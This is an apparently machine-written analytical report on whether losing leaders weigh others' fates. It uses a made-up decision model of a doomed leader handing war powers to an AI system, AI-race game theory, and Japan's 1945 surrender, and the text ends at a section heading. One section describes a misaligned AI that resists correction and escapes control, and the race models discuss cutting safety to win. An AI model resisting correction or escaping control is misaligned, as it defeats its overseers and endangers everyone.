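# Whether doomed leaders still care about outcomes beyond their own survival

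## What it means for a leader to be doomed, and what may still matter to them

A doomed leader is a decision-maker who expects death, prison, exile or the total loss of position unless events turn. Lost wars, coups and revolutions have produced such leaders before, but artificial intelligence gives them a choice that none of their predecessors had. The head of a government that is losing a war could accept defeat and ruin, meaning the personal fate the leader expects after giving in. Or the leader could give an AI system broad powers over the armed forces, the economy and the computer networks, in the hope that it can still win. The system might win the war, but it might also escape the control of the people who switched it on and, in the worst case, kill or permanently disempower everyone, including the leader's own side.

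For a leader who cares only about personal survival, that worst case is hardly worse than losing. Whether real leaders would agree depends on their residual concern, meaning whatever they still value apart from their own survival and office. A leader who has grandchildren, or who regards the country as their life's work, still has something to lose after their own death.

### Gambling for resurrection

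The standard term for wild risk-taking by losing leaders is gambling for resurrection, which means choosing a risky course with a poor average result because only an unlikely success would save the leader. The standard explanation, from Downs and Rocke (1994) in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, is that citizens cannot oversee their government well. They know much less about a foreign conflict than the government does, so they cannot tell whether a decision to fight was sensible when the leader made it. Instead, they judge by how the war turned out and dismiss leaders who lose. This punishes some leaders who made the best decision open to them, but the threat does discourage reckless wars. It also gives a leader whose war is going badly a reason to fight on after a well-informed public would have ended it, because stopping means dismissal.

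In ice hockey, for example, a team that is a goal down near the end of a game may swap its goalkeeper for an extra attacker. Zaman and Tan's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie* puts each team's normal chance of scoring in any ten seconds at 0.65%. After the swap, the trailing team's chance rises to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.3%. On average, the trailing team therefore falls further behind, but it gets no league points whether it loses by one goal or two. In the model that Zaman and Tan build on, the trailing coach makes the swap with about six minutes left.

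Real coaches wait much longer, usually until the last minute or so. According to Chicago Booth, Clifford Asness and Aaron Brown, who devised that model, suspect that coaches are protecting their reputations, because a coach who loses after an odd-looking gamble looks worse than one who loses in the normal way. So even in a game, losers are less inclined to gamble once they have something else at stake. War also differs from the game because a leader's failed gamble mostly harms other people, whereas conceding goals hurts nobody.

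### How bad the fall usually is

Downs and Rocke's leader stands to lose office. A doomed leader expects worse, and some have good reason to. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) traced what happened to national leaders in the year after they lost power, from 1919 to 2003. Their fates differed greatly depending on whether they left in a regular or irregular way. A regular exit follows the country's own rules, as when a leader retires, reaches a term limit or loses an election. An irregular exit breaks those rules, nearly always through force or the threat of it, such as a coup, revolt, assassination or foreign invasion. About 8% of leaders who left regularly suffered exile, jail or violent death, compared with about 80% of those who left irregularly (41% exile, 22% jail and 18% violent death). One of the 1,298 leaders who left regularly died violently, compared with 83 of the 473 who left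 irregularly.

A head of government who expects to lose an election therefore has little to fear compared with one who expects a coup or an invading army. Defeat in war makes a dangerous exit more likely, so Goemans rejects Downs and Rocke's premise that a leader already facing dismissal will be no worse off after losing a war. A president who could have retired quietly may instead be executed. The premise is more plausible for a leader who expects to be executed anyway.

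About half of the 80% figure is exile, which can mean very different things. Archbishop Makarios of Cyprus, whom a coup drove out in 1974, was back as president within five months. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia fled to Saudi Arabia in 2011, was sentenced to life in prison in his absence, and died abroad eight years later. Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022), in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, followed 91 leaders who went into exile between 1970 and 2014. Of these, 53 (58%) eventually returned home, after an average of more than six years. Among the 53, 58% held public office again and 19% led the country again. In a later version, *Life after exile*, Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa (2025) conclude that most exiled leaders go home and "resume power", but in the 2022 data fewer than half of the 91 returned and held office again. Their main objection, that exile should not be grouped with execution,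 still stands. Without exile, Goemans's figures show that about 40% of leaders who left office irregularly went to jail or died, compared with 2.5% of those who left regularly. The fear is still realistic, though a leader with a safe place to flee to is less doomed than one without.

The other correction concerns time, because sudden and violent ruin has become rarer while slower ruin through the courts has become more common. Da Ros and Gehrke (2024), in *Convicting Politicians for Corruption*, estimate that the chance of death, jail or exile within a year of leaving office, across all kinds of exit, fell from more than 30% in 1960–80 to 12% in 2000–15. The share of former heads of government with a criminal conviction in their own country rose from 2% in the mid-1990s to 9% in 2020, and the corruption convictions came an average of 6.5 years after the leader left office. Goemans's one-year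 window, which is meant to exclude punishment for things leaders did after their fall, misses nearly all of these.

### What may outlast the leader

The main things a doomed leader may still care about are family, dynasty, nation, cause and reputation. The important fact about each is whether it would survive the leader's defeat.

Family here means living relatives, who are often in danger themselves. *Why a ruling family can fall without the ruling system falling* (Asiedu, 2026) compares six African countries after the fall of a long-standing ruler or ruling family. It finds that relatives with political or economic roles make attractive targets for prosecution, because they are visible symbols of the old order and have lost their protector. Egyptian courts convicted Hosni Mubarak's two sons along with their father. In Gabon the authorities detained Sylvia and Noureddin Bongo, the wife and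 son of the deposed president, and pursued them in their absence after they left the country. In August 2026 a Damascus court sentenced Bashar al-Assad and his younger brother to death in absentia (Naharnet, *Former Syrian President Assad sentenced to death in absentia*, 2026). It also sentenced to death a cousin, who was held in a cage in the courtroom. Love of family thus gives a losing ruler a reason to avoid anything that might kill everyone, but also a reason to avoid losing.

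A dynasty is a family's hold on power from one generation to the next, and it can end while every member of the family is still alive. The Assad dynasty lasted five decades. A ruler who mainly wants their children to be safe might accept comfortable exile, but one who wants their children to succeed them in power would see it as defeat.

A nation usually survives its leader's defeat. It still has its people and most of its towns, so a leader who cares about them has reason to stop fighting early, unless convinced that the enemy intends to wipe the nation out. A cause, such as a religion, an ideology or a party, can also carry on under other people. Angola shows that a leader's cause can survive while his family suffers. José Eduardo dos Santos gave up the presidency in 2017 to a successor from his own party, the MPLA. The party stayed in power, but a court convicted his son José Filomeno,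 and his daughter Isabel faced investigations and frozen assets. If dos Santos had cared only about the party, he would have lost almost nothing by handing over power.

Reputation, the last of the five, requires people who remember the leader. It can survive a defeat and even gain from one, depending on whose opinion the leader values. A leader who wants the thanks of the capital's inhabitants will spare the city, but one who wants to be remembered as the commander who never surrendered may let it burn. Residual concern therefore doesn't always lead to moderation.

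### Restraint, indifference and spite

Suppose an adviser tells the losing leader that the AI system has a one-in-ten chance of winning the war and a one-in-ten chance of escaping control for good. A leader who refuses to use it because of what its escape would do to other people is showing restraint, which means passing up a course that might have saved them. Formal theory is needed to work out how bad the odds must be before a leader with a given amount of concern for others would refuse.

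An indifferent leader gives no weight to what happens to others after their own fall. Such a leader agrees to the adviser's proposal, and would do so even with one chance in a thousand of success if the only alternative were execution. But the leader gains nothing from the harm itself, so they would leave the system off if a foreign government offered a safe and comfortable exile, and would have no motive to give the order if nothing could save the war.

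Spite is a willingness to suffer harm, or to impose it on everyone, to keep a rival or a people seen as unworthy from prospering. A spiteful leader may order destruction after the last chance of victory has gone, and may turn down exile to do so. Indifference and spite are therefore easiest to tell apart late, when destruction can no longer help the leader who orders it. Before then, an indifferent leader and a spiteful one can behave identically, and real leaders may well have a mixture of both motives that changes from week to week.

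The adviser's second number concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its users did not intend and would reject. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than writing out its aims directly, and what it ends up pursuing can differ from what they wanted in ways their tests fail to reveal. When this happens in a weak system, it produces bad answers or broken software, and someone turns it off. A system capable of winning a war is harder to turn off, because the abilities that would defeat an enemy, such as breaking into networks, directing weapons and out-planning a general staff, would work just as well against the government that deployed it. Most aims are also easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so a system with the wrong aims would tend to resist correction. Because software can run in many countries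 at once, the damage need not be geographically limited, unlike a defeated army's losses. Here, "catastrophe" means that a misaligned AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

### Why motives are hard to see

Historical records don't directly show a leader's residual concern. Goemans's account of Idi Amin's 1978 invasion of Tanzania illustrates the problem. Amin, the ruler of Uganda, described the operation as a precaution against infiltration by exiles. Milton Obote, the president he had overthrown, was living in Tanzania and called it a desperate attempt to escape the results of Amin's plots against his own army. According to a third account, Amin hoped that plunder would buy off restless soldiers. Amin had strong reasons to lie, and Obote wanted to regain the presidency. In territory they had retaken, Tanzanian troops found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where no fighting with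 Tanzanians had occurred, and the Tanzanian commanders concluded that these were executed mutineers. This evidence favours Obote's version, which Goemans accepts, but it comes from Amin's enemies in the war.

The people who later write the history also have interests. Asiedu points out that when a new government prosecutes the old ruler's family, it also weakens a rival network and distances itself from the past, though the legal consequences are no less real. Fallen leaders and their lieutenants tell their stories to judges or in memoirs, so they will tend to remember having tried to save lives.

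Behaviour is better evidence than words, but it too has several possible explanations. If a capital is still intact when the enemy arrives, the ruler may have cared about the people in it, or may have traded the intact city for safe passage abroad. The demolition teams may also have had no explosives, or an officer may have ignored the order to destroy the city. Only the first explanation involves residual concern, but an outside observer would see the same undamaged city in every case. Weakness and disobedience are especially likely to mislead, because a leader who is about to fall is usually losing both the means of destruction and the people willing to use them. Observers can also miss real concern, as when retreating soldiers burn a town that the leader wanted to spare.

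Each kind of evidence handles this problem differently. Theoretical work assumes a motive and works out what would follow, which leaves open how many leaders have that motive. Historical cases can sometimes reveal a leader's motive, especially where a written order survives from the time or where the leader had working weapons and obedient staff but still held back. However, there are few such cases, and historians tend to pick the dramatic ones. Statistical studies of leaders' incentives cover hundreds of careers and can show whether expected punishment goes along with riskier policy, but their data sets record events such as coups and prison terms and don't measure motives such as love of country. In an experiment, the researcher controls the options, so nobody holds back for lack of means or because a subordinate refused. But the participants are ordinary people playing for modest sums,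 and they face no threat of execution. No leader is known to have faced the exact decision this question is about, so any answer has to be an inference from people who faced different ones.

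## What theory predicts about concern, indifference and spite

The simple model below illustrates how bad the odds must be before a losing leader refuses to switch on the AI system. It was created for this report and uses made-up numbers.

The leader can accept defeat, which means execution, or gamble on the system. The gamble wins the war with probability p and causes catastrophe with probability q. Otherwise it ends in ordinary defeat and the leader dies anyway. The leader values their own survival at 1 and their death at 0. The fate of others, such as the leader's family, is worth W after victory, D after defeat and 0 after catastrophe. The weight λ (lambda) measures how much the leader cares about that fate compared with their own survival. An indifferent leader has a λ of 0.

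Accepting defeat is therefore worth λD. The gamble is worth 1 + λW with probability p, nothing with probability q, and λD the rest of the time. The leader does better by gambling if

p + λ[p(W − D) − qD] > 0

The first p is the leader's own chance of survival. The term in square brackets is the gamble's average effect on the object of concern, which may gain from victory but would be lost in a catastrophe. For an indifferent leader, only the first p remains, so any chance of victory justifies the gamble, however large q is.

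### How the object of concern changes the choice

Suppose the system has a one-in-five chance of winning the war and a one-in-ten chance of causing catastrophe (p = 0.2, q = 0.1), and let W be 1. The leader's family could live safely abroad after a defeat, so D is 0.9. Victory would make the family only slightly better off, so the chance of winning adds 0.02 (0.2 × 0.1) to its expected outcome, while the risk of catastrophe subtracts 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9). The gamble therefore lowers the family's expected outcome by 0.07 and raises the leader's own by 0.2. The leader refuses only if λ is above 0.2 ÷ 0.07, or about 2.9.

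That is a demanding standard. A parent who is barely willing to die to save their family from certain death has a λ of 1, and would gamble. A leader with a λ of 2.9 would die to spare their family a 35% chance of death. Many parents believe they would do this, but few ever face the choice.

Suppose the leader cares about a dynasty that defeat would end, so that D is only 0.1. The chance of victory adds 0.18 to the dynasty's prospects, and the risk of catastrophe subtracts 0.01. The gamble benefits both leader and dynasty, so concern favours it at every λ, and a leader who cares more about the dynasty has more reason to gamble. Some dynasties survive defeat, as Hirohito's did in 1945, and D is then higher. In general, concern can restrain a leader only if D is more than p/(p + q) of W. With these odds, the object must keep more than two-thirds of its value after a defeat.

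The leader acts on the odds they believe, which may be wrong. If the leader with the safe family thinks that q is 0.02, the family's expected loss from catastrophe is 0.018, slightly less than its expected gain of 0.02 from victory. Even a leader who cares only about the family then gambles, so an over-optimistic adviser can lead a loving parent to make the same choice as an indifferent one.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of p to q. If a more capable system doubled both the chance of victory and the chance of catastrophe, the threshold would still be 2.9. It would also be 2.9 if the chances were two in a thousand and one in a thousand. If victory and catastrophe are equally likely, the threshold falls to 1.25.

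The model leaves out some things that could change the answer. It treats defeat after a failed gamble as no worse than defeat today, but more months of war usually mean more damage. If fighting on would lower the family's prospects after defeat from 0.9 to 0.8, the threshold falls to about 1.4, because a failed gamble now leaves the family worse off than defeat today. Pride can have the opposite effect. Leaders who want to be known for never surrendering may be happier with their reputation after a failed gamble than after giving in, which would make them more willing to gamble.

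An offer of exile also lowers the threshold. Suppose exile is worth 0.1 to the leader, a tenth as much as surviving in victory, and the offer lapses if the leader fights on. The personal gain from gambling drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and the leader with the safe family refuses to gamble at any λ above about 1.4. If exile is worth more than 0.2, even an indifferent leader accepts it. With a λ of 3, the dynast would accept exile only if it were worth more than 0.71, because exile does nothing for the dynasty.

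### Adding spite

In the model, a spiteful leader suffers a penalty, σ (sigma), whenever the rival wins. Accepting defeat makes this penalty certain. Gambling avoids it if the leader wins or catastrophe strikes, since the rival wins in neither case. Spite therefore raises the expected payoff from gambling, relative to accepting defeat, by (p + q)σ.

If σ is 1, the leader hates the rival's victory as much as their own death. The threshold for the leader with the safe family rises from 2.9 to about 7.1, so this leader holds back only if they would die to spare their family a 14% chance of death. Some participants in laboratory experiments pay to make other people worse off, so a σ above zero is realistic, but its size in a head of government is unknown.

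Once victory is impossible, p is 0 and the leader has nothing personal to gain from the gamble. A leader then prefers the gamble only if σ is greater than λD, because it might bring the rival down too. Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own infrastructure in March 1945, at about this stage of a lost war.

### Heirs and the long view

The dynast's eagerness to gamble seems to clash with the well-known argument in Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that hereditary rulers take better care of their countries. Olson starts with a roving bandit, who takes everything because whatever he leaves will go to the next thief. A bandit who settles and becomes the only thief in a territory does better by taking a regular share as tax, since people who keep part of what they produce will go on producing. He also has reason to pay for order and public works. If he collects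 a third of all income, he gains from spending another dollar on them as long as it raises national income by more than three dollars.

All this depends on the ruler expecting to stay. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and pays 5 a year in tax, and ignore interest. A ruler with one year left gets 95 more by seizing the mill than by taxing it. One who expects to rule for thirty years would collect 150 in tax, so he does better to leave it alone. Olson argues that in the extreme case, an autocrat with no reason to think about the country's future output becomes a roving bandit again. Such a ruler is indifferent to the country's future rather than spiteful towards it.

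An heir lengthens this horizon. An old king may have only a year to live, but if he expects his son to collect the taxes after him, and cares about that, he has reason to spare the mill. Olson thinks this helps explain why dynastic succession was so common, even though a king's son is almost never the most talented person for the job. A known heir also makes a struggle over the succession less likely. In support, Olson cites the many confiscations, unpaid debts and debased coinages of past autocrats, and the old belief that a king's long life was good for his subjects. These examples fit the theory, but they don't compare rulers with and without heirs.

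Olson's argument for a king's restraint assumes that he both values the succession and expects it to happen. A doomed ruler may value it as much as ever, but he can no longer expect it unless the war turns in his favor. Wanting his son to succeed him, which would make a secure king patient, now gives him a reason to gamble. Olson's argument is therefore a good reason to expect restraint only from a secure dynasty.

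### Needing other people to outlive us

A lost war can destroy a dynasty but leaves humanity as a whole almost untouched. For a leader who cares about humanity, D is nearly as high as W, and the threshold is about 2 at the odds used above. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler believes that people do, in one respect, care more about humanity than about their own lives, though few think of themselves that way.

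In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the continued life of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine knowing that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent just because they won't be there to see the destruction. Much of the horror would come from knowing that everyone they love will die early. To exclude early deaths, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can still live to old age, but no one will be born after them.

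James imagines a world of apathy and despair, and Scheffler finds this plausible. Cancer research would lose most of its point, because a cure might take decades and would help people only briefly. Efforts to build up a nation or carry on a tradition would be bound to fail, and writers would lose their future readers. Scheffler suspects that even music and good food would give less pleasure. His more modest central claim, the "afterlife conjecture", is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of the things they do.

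He then points out that everyone now alive will die before very long, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. Universal infertility would cause one, even though it would not shorten anyone's life. This seems to imply that, in some ways, the arrival of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

If this is right, a leader needn't be especially kind to have something to lose from a catastrophe. A leader who wants to be remembered in history books needs there to be future historians, and one who is devoted to the party needs it to have future members. Scheffler adds that, for some people, the survival of their nation matters almost as much as the survival of the people they love.

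Most of Scheffler's argument, however, concerns what people depend on rather than what they would give up. He mainly claims that our projects would feel pointless if humanity were about to end. A leader who expects to be executed next week has little time left to feel that way. Scheffler comes closer to the leader's problem when he imagines a choice between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the last human on Earth. He would choose to die sooner without hesitation, and he suspects that many others would too. But a thoroughly selfish person might also turn down a lonely life on an empty planet, and Scheffler himself warns against treating his preference as a sign of hidden altruism. The losing leader has a more tempting option, because catastrophe is only a possibility and success means living on in power, among other people.

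Scheffler doesn't claim that everyone shares these attitudes, and he accepts that guesses about how people would react can't be verified. In James's novel, the people who escape the general despair either lack imagination or have an "egotism so powerful that no external catastrophe can prevail against it". Some dictators might have egotism of this kind. People who expect a life after death may be another exception, and Scheffler sees a danger that their belief could make preventing the end of life on Earth seem less urgent.

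The lectures grew into a book, *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies from other philosophers. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Harry Frankfurt doubts that the wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implies, and suggests that it may be little more than a product of natural selection. This matters less for predicting behaviour than for judging character, because an evolved instinct can also lead a leader to refuse to gamble. Susan Wolf accepts that news of humanity's approaching end would be disorienting, but argues that people should eventually "snap out of it", because they could still make beautiful things, learn and help each other.

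Timmerman's *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* develops a similar objection. He argues that most people's work and hobbies are meant to benefit people who are already alive. He describes an artist who is carving an ice sculpture for a single evening's exhibition when she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much before it melts, so he thinks it would be a mistake for her to value it less. He still allows that people could reasonably lament the lack of future generations.

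Wolf and Timmerman mainly discuss how people ought to react, so Scheffler could still be right about how they actually would. Their most reassuring examples also leave the living unharmed. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would kill Alice's guests too, so even a leader with no interest in posterity would have something to fear if they cared about anyone now alive. The objections weaken the idea that every leader secretly depends on future generations, but not the idea that leaders care about their family and country.

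### When a rival's victory seems as bad as catastrophe

A leader may care about humanity and still regard an enemy's victory as almost as bad as disaster for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) represents this attitude as a number called enmity. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can speed up by taking fewer precautions. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if the winning AI causes disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a team with an enmity of 0.4 considers a rival's success 40% as bad as disaster. At an enmity of 1, the team considers the two equally bad.

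Enmity determines how much danger the runner-up will accept to catch up. Each team has a capability score and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Suppose everyone knows that the top team is 0.2 ahead in capability. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety more than 0.2 below the top team's. If enmity is 1, losing is worth nothing to the runner-up, so it would accept almost any risk. The top team can stay ahead only by cutting its safety to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the runner-up has less reason to take risks, and the top team can raise its safety to 0.4. If enmity is 0.2 or below, the top team can set its safety to 1 and still win.

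The losing leader in the earlier model fits on the same scale, with

e = 1 − (λD − σ)/(1 + λW)

For an indifferent doomed leader, execution after defeat is as bad as death in a catastrophe, so enmity, e, is 1. A leader gambles whenever e is greater than q/(p + q), which is one-third with the odds used above. Enough love for a safe family can bring enmity below that threshold, but the dynast's enmity never falls below 0.9, however strong the concern. A leader whose spite outweighs concern has an enmity above 1 and would rather see disaster than the rival's triumph. Armstrong and colleagues mention spiteful leaders but exclude them from their analysis, so their results don't cover the most dangerous kind of leader.

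In their model, lower enmity always means lower risk or none, and rivals can act to reduce enmity. Bova and colleagues examine an agreement in which the winning firm gives part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the other firms regard this use of the money as 40% as bad as disaster. An enmity of 0.8 is then equivalent to 0.5, and with the same lead of 0.2, the top team's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

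Generous surrender terms could have a similar effect in a war. A guarantee for the leader's family raises D, and a guarantee for the leader makes accepting defeat less bad for them personally. But the leader has to believe the promise. Firms face the same problem, since the winner of an AI race might become powerful enough to ignore its commitments.

### When the rival might cause the same catastrophe

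So far, a leader who accepts defeat has removed the risk of catastrophe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race in which holding back does not remove it. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the mental work humans can). Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe, and the state that deployed it takes a prize worth V while the other gets nothing. With probability 1 − π it ruins both states, and each suffers a loss of C. Tan calls this loss D, but here D already stands for the value of what survives defeat.

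Going first is worth πV − (1 − π)C − I. Coming second is worth −(1 − π)C, because the second state suffers the same ruin if the first state's system goes wrong. The ruin term appears in both, so it cancels out, and a state is better off going first whenever V is greater than I/π. If I is 1 and π is 0.5, going first is better for any prize above 2, whether C is 10 or 10,000.

On its own merits, deployment would be worthwhile only if the prize also made up for the expected ruin. With C at 10, the prize would have to be above 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region", where each state deploys for fear of coming second even though it expects a net loss from doing so. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, and with C at 100 it runs from 2 to 102. This contradicts the common hope that a terrible enough risk will make everyone careful.

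Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. The cancellation therefore occurs only if the rival's course is exactly as dangerous as one's own.

Tan gives a formula for states with different chances of deploying safely. When the winner takes everything, the advantage of going first is

π(self)V − I + C[π(self) − π(rival)]

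Tan uses the formula to analyse a state that considers itself more careful than its rival. If its own system has a 0.5 chance of being safe and the rival's only 0.3, the last term is +2 when C is 10, and the state should deploy even if the prize is worthless. The same formula can be applied when the rival is the more careful of the two. If the rival's system has a 0.7 chance of being safe, the prize must exceed 6 to justify deployment. If the rival's course is completely safe, the prize must exceed 12, the point at which deployment is worthwhile on its own merits. The suicide region then disappears, and a larger catastrophe again deters deployment.

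Many doomed leaders would be in this last position. An enemy winning with tanks and infantry threatens the leader's life but not humanity's survival. Refusing the AI system would then remove the risk of catastrophe, just as not attacking does in the nuclear case.

Even so, deterrence would work only on a leader who still cares about others. Tan assumes that the loss from ruin, C, is the same for both sides, but acknowledges that in practice it might not be. A leader who will be executed after losing has nothing more to lose personally in a catastrophe, so that leader's C depends entirely on concern for others. If the leader has no such concern, C is zero and a safe rival makes no difference.

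The position is worse if the enemy is also relying on a dangerous AI system, because surrender then carries some risk of catastrophe. In the illustrative model, only the risk that the leader's gamble adds counts against it. For the leader with the safe family, a 5% risk after surrender raises the threshold from 2.9 to 8. If the risk after surrender is 10%, the same as the total risk after gambling, concern for the family favours the gamble at every λ.

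Tan also assumes that the rival will press ahead whatever the other side does. Tan compares this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, who found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a misaligned system outweighs the advantage of being first. They model states that have not started racing and can still choose to cooperate, whereas Tan's states are already in the race. A doomed leader's enemy may fit neither description, because a side that is winning comfortably has little reason to run a large risk.

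In Tan's formula, if a leader thinks the enemy's system is more dangerous than their own, caring more about humanity gives them a stronger reason to deploy first. The decision therefore depends heavily on what the leader believes about the enemy, and a leader who wants to gamble has a motive to believe the worst.

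## Leaders who accepted defeat

In the model above, concern for others holds a losing leader back only if most of what they care about would survive the defeat. Leaders who gave in while they could still have fought on provide a way to check this. The best documented case is Japan in August 1945, because several of the men involved kept notes or wrote memoirs.

### Japan, August 1945

According to Bix (2005) in *Japan's Surrender Decision and the Monarchy*, by July 1945 Japan had almost no oil and hardly any navy, and American bombers had destroyed all or part of sixty-four cities. It still had a large army and a plan called Ketsu Go, or "Operation Decisive", to make the coming American invasion so bloody that Washington would offer a negotiated peace. The plan was a gamble for resurrection that risked the lives of the population. According to American Heritage's *What Were the Japanese Thinking?*,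 the army massed between 700,000 and 900,000 men on Kyushu, the southernmost main island, and assembled 10,000 aircraft, about half of them for suicide attacks. Men aged 15 to 60 and women aged 17 to 40 had to join a militia. The army spoke of the "honorable death of 100 million", in effect the whole nation.

Only Emperor Hirohito and the "Big Six", the members of the Supreme Council for the Direction of the War, could end the war. The council could act only unanimously, and the army could bring down any cabinet by withdrawing its minister. Hirohito did not know whether he would keep his throne, lose it or stand trial. The Potsdam Declaration, the Allied ultimatum of 26 July, demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and trials for war criminals, but did not mention the emperor. He was therefore less certainly doomed than the leader in the model, though fighting on offered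 him no safety either.

Japan's leaders said they were defending the kokutai, usually translated as "national polity", meaning a national order with the emperor at its centre. The word was vague enough that each could define it in his own way. According to Bix, the army and navy chiefs equated it with the emperor's right of supreme command, through which they controlled the armed forces. For Hirohito it meant the survival of the dynasty and his own continuation on the throne.

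On 8 June an imperial conference, a formal meeting in the emperor's presence, reduced Japan's war aims to preserving the kokutai and defending the home islands. The resolution still committed Japan to fight to the end. But Shoji argues in *Japanese Termination of the Pacific War* that the narrower aims made surrender easier, because ministers could now consider the war's purpose achieved if the throne survived. The earlier aim of building an Asian empire would have ruled out any compromise. Shoji cites Paul Kecskemeti, a RAND Corporation analyst who argued in 1958 that a loser may quit if it expects its core values to survive even the winner's complete victory. Kecskemeti's condition is close to the one in the model.

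#### The same concern first prolonged the war

The army accepted the new aim but concluded that Japan should keep fighting. Its officers believed that the Allies would spare the throne only after Japan had dealt them a heavy blow, and for months Hirohito agreed. In February 1945 Prince Konoe, a former prime minister, urged him to end the war. Hirohito preferred to wait for a victory on Okinawa, according to Willamette University's *Bix on the Monolgues and Hirohito's War Responsibility*. Konoe was just as attached to the monarchy, but he feared that a longer war would end in a communist revolution. By Bix's figures, the battle of Okinawa killed at least 270,000 people on the Japanese side, more than half of them non-combatants.

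Hirohito lost confidence in the army in June. The army's chief of staff told him that the forces in Manchuria had enough ammunition for only one battle. An admiral he had sent to inspect the home defences described suicide boats that ran on used car engines, and a prince reported that the army was making shovels out of scrap from American bombs. By 20 June Hirohito was telling his foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, to end the war as quickly as possible.

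He did not yet mean surrender. Togo asked the Soviet Union, still neutral, to mediate. His ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, thought this hopeless and advised him to accept unconditional surrender, with the sole exception of preserving the imperial house. Togo refused. American Heritage treats the refusal as proof that an American promise to keep the throne would not have ended the war in July. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes more cautiously that Togo was probably unable or unwilling to take a soft line in an official cable. Sato himself gave the best argument against fighting on for the emperor's sake when he wrote in his message that it was "meaningless to prove one's devotion by wrecking the State".

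Hirohito kept waiting for a reply from Moscow after the Potsdam ultimatum. In *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, Hasegawa (2007) points out that on 30 July the emperor's main worry was the safety of the three sacred treasures that symbolised the imperial house. American incendiary raids killed more than 10,000 Japanese in the eleven days between the ultimatum and the bombing of Hiroshima.

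#### The two imperial conferences

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August killed at least 70,000 people immediately. Early on 9 August, Soviet armies invaded Manchuria. The Big Six met that morning and learned during the meeting that a second atomic bomb had hit Nagasaki. They split three to three. The prime minister, the navy minister and Togo would accept the Potsdam terms if the imperial institution survived. The army minister and the two chiefs of staff also demanded, as conditions, that Japan disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and not be occupied.

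Shortly before midnight they took the deadlock to Hirohito, who chose the one-condition offer. Its wording was more demanding than Togo's draft because Kiichiro Hiranuma, an extreme nationalist, had persuaded the conference to protect the emperor's "prerogatives" as sovereign ruler. That would have let the emperor block an occupying power's reforms. The Americans replied that the emperor would be subject to the Allied commander and that the Japanese people would eventually choose their own form of government. The council split again. At a second conference on 14 August Hirohito told the council to accept the American terms.

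In those four days Hirohito gave up his legal powers but kept his hopes for the dynasty. The concession is more informative than anything he said about his motives, because he lost power by making it. Hasegawa concludes that the imperial house mattered to him far more than the prerogatives did. American Heritage cites a 13 August diary entry by his closest adviser, Koichi Kido, that suggests the same. Hirohito reasoned that the throne could not last without the people's support, even if the Americans wanted to keep it, so he might as well leave its fate to the people.

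#### What Hirohito said, and when he said it

Hirohito's recorded words on 9–10 August were mostly about the army. He complained that the defences on the most important invasion beach were unfinished and that military plans never matched results. According to the cabinet secretary's recollection, he also asked how anyone could hand Japan on to later generations if all its people died. On 14 August he said that further war would reduce the nation to ashes, and that Japan could hope to rebuild "as long as some seeds remain". Shoji sees these words as a sign of how much Japan's leadership differed from Germany's, where Hitler had ordered the destruction of the country's infrastructure five months earlier.

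Hirohito's explanations for the surrender also varied with his audience. His broadcast to the public on 15 August mentioned the enemy's cruel new bomb. His message to the armed forces two days later left out the bomb and cited the Soviet attack. Richard Frank, writing for the National WWII Museum, attributes the difference to the fact that Soviet armies threatened the troops on the Asian mainland, while atomic bombs did not. In a private letter to his son, Hirohito blamed the defeat on Japan's neglect of science and its contempt for Britain and America, which doesn't explain much about his decision to surrender.

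The fullest account is the "Monologue", which Hirohito dictated to palace officials in five sessions in March and April 1946. Wakabayashi, in *Emperor Hirohito on Localized Aggression in China*, advises caution. The Tokyo war crimes trials were about to open. General MacArthur, who ran the occupation, had already decided not to indict Hirohito, and an aide had probably told the emperor so, but Hirohito was considering abdication and may still have felt in danger. In 1991 three of the four Japanese historians who debated the document's purpose thought that he had not made it to protest his innocence, though in it he denied personal responsibility for the war. Bix reports that he also claimed to have surrendered to save lives. In another retrospective statement, quoted in the Willamette notes, Hirohito said he had surrendered mainly because the Japanese race would otherwise perish, and secondly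 to defend the kokutai. So he still cited the throne as a motive when he had good reason to stress his love for his people.

#### The throne, the people and the shocks of August

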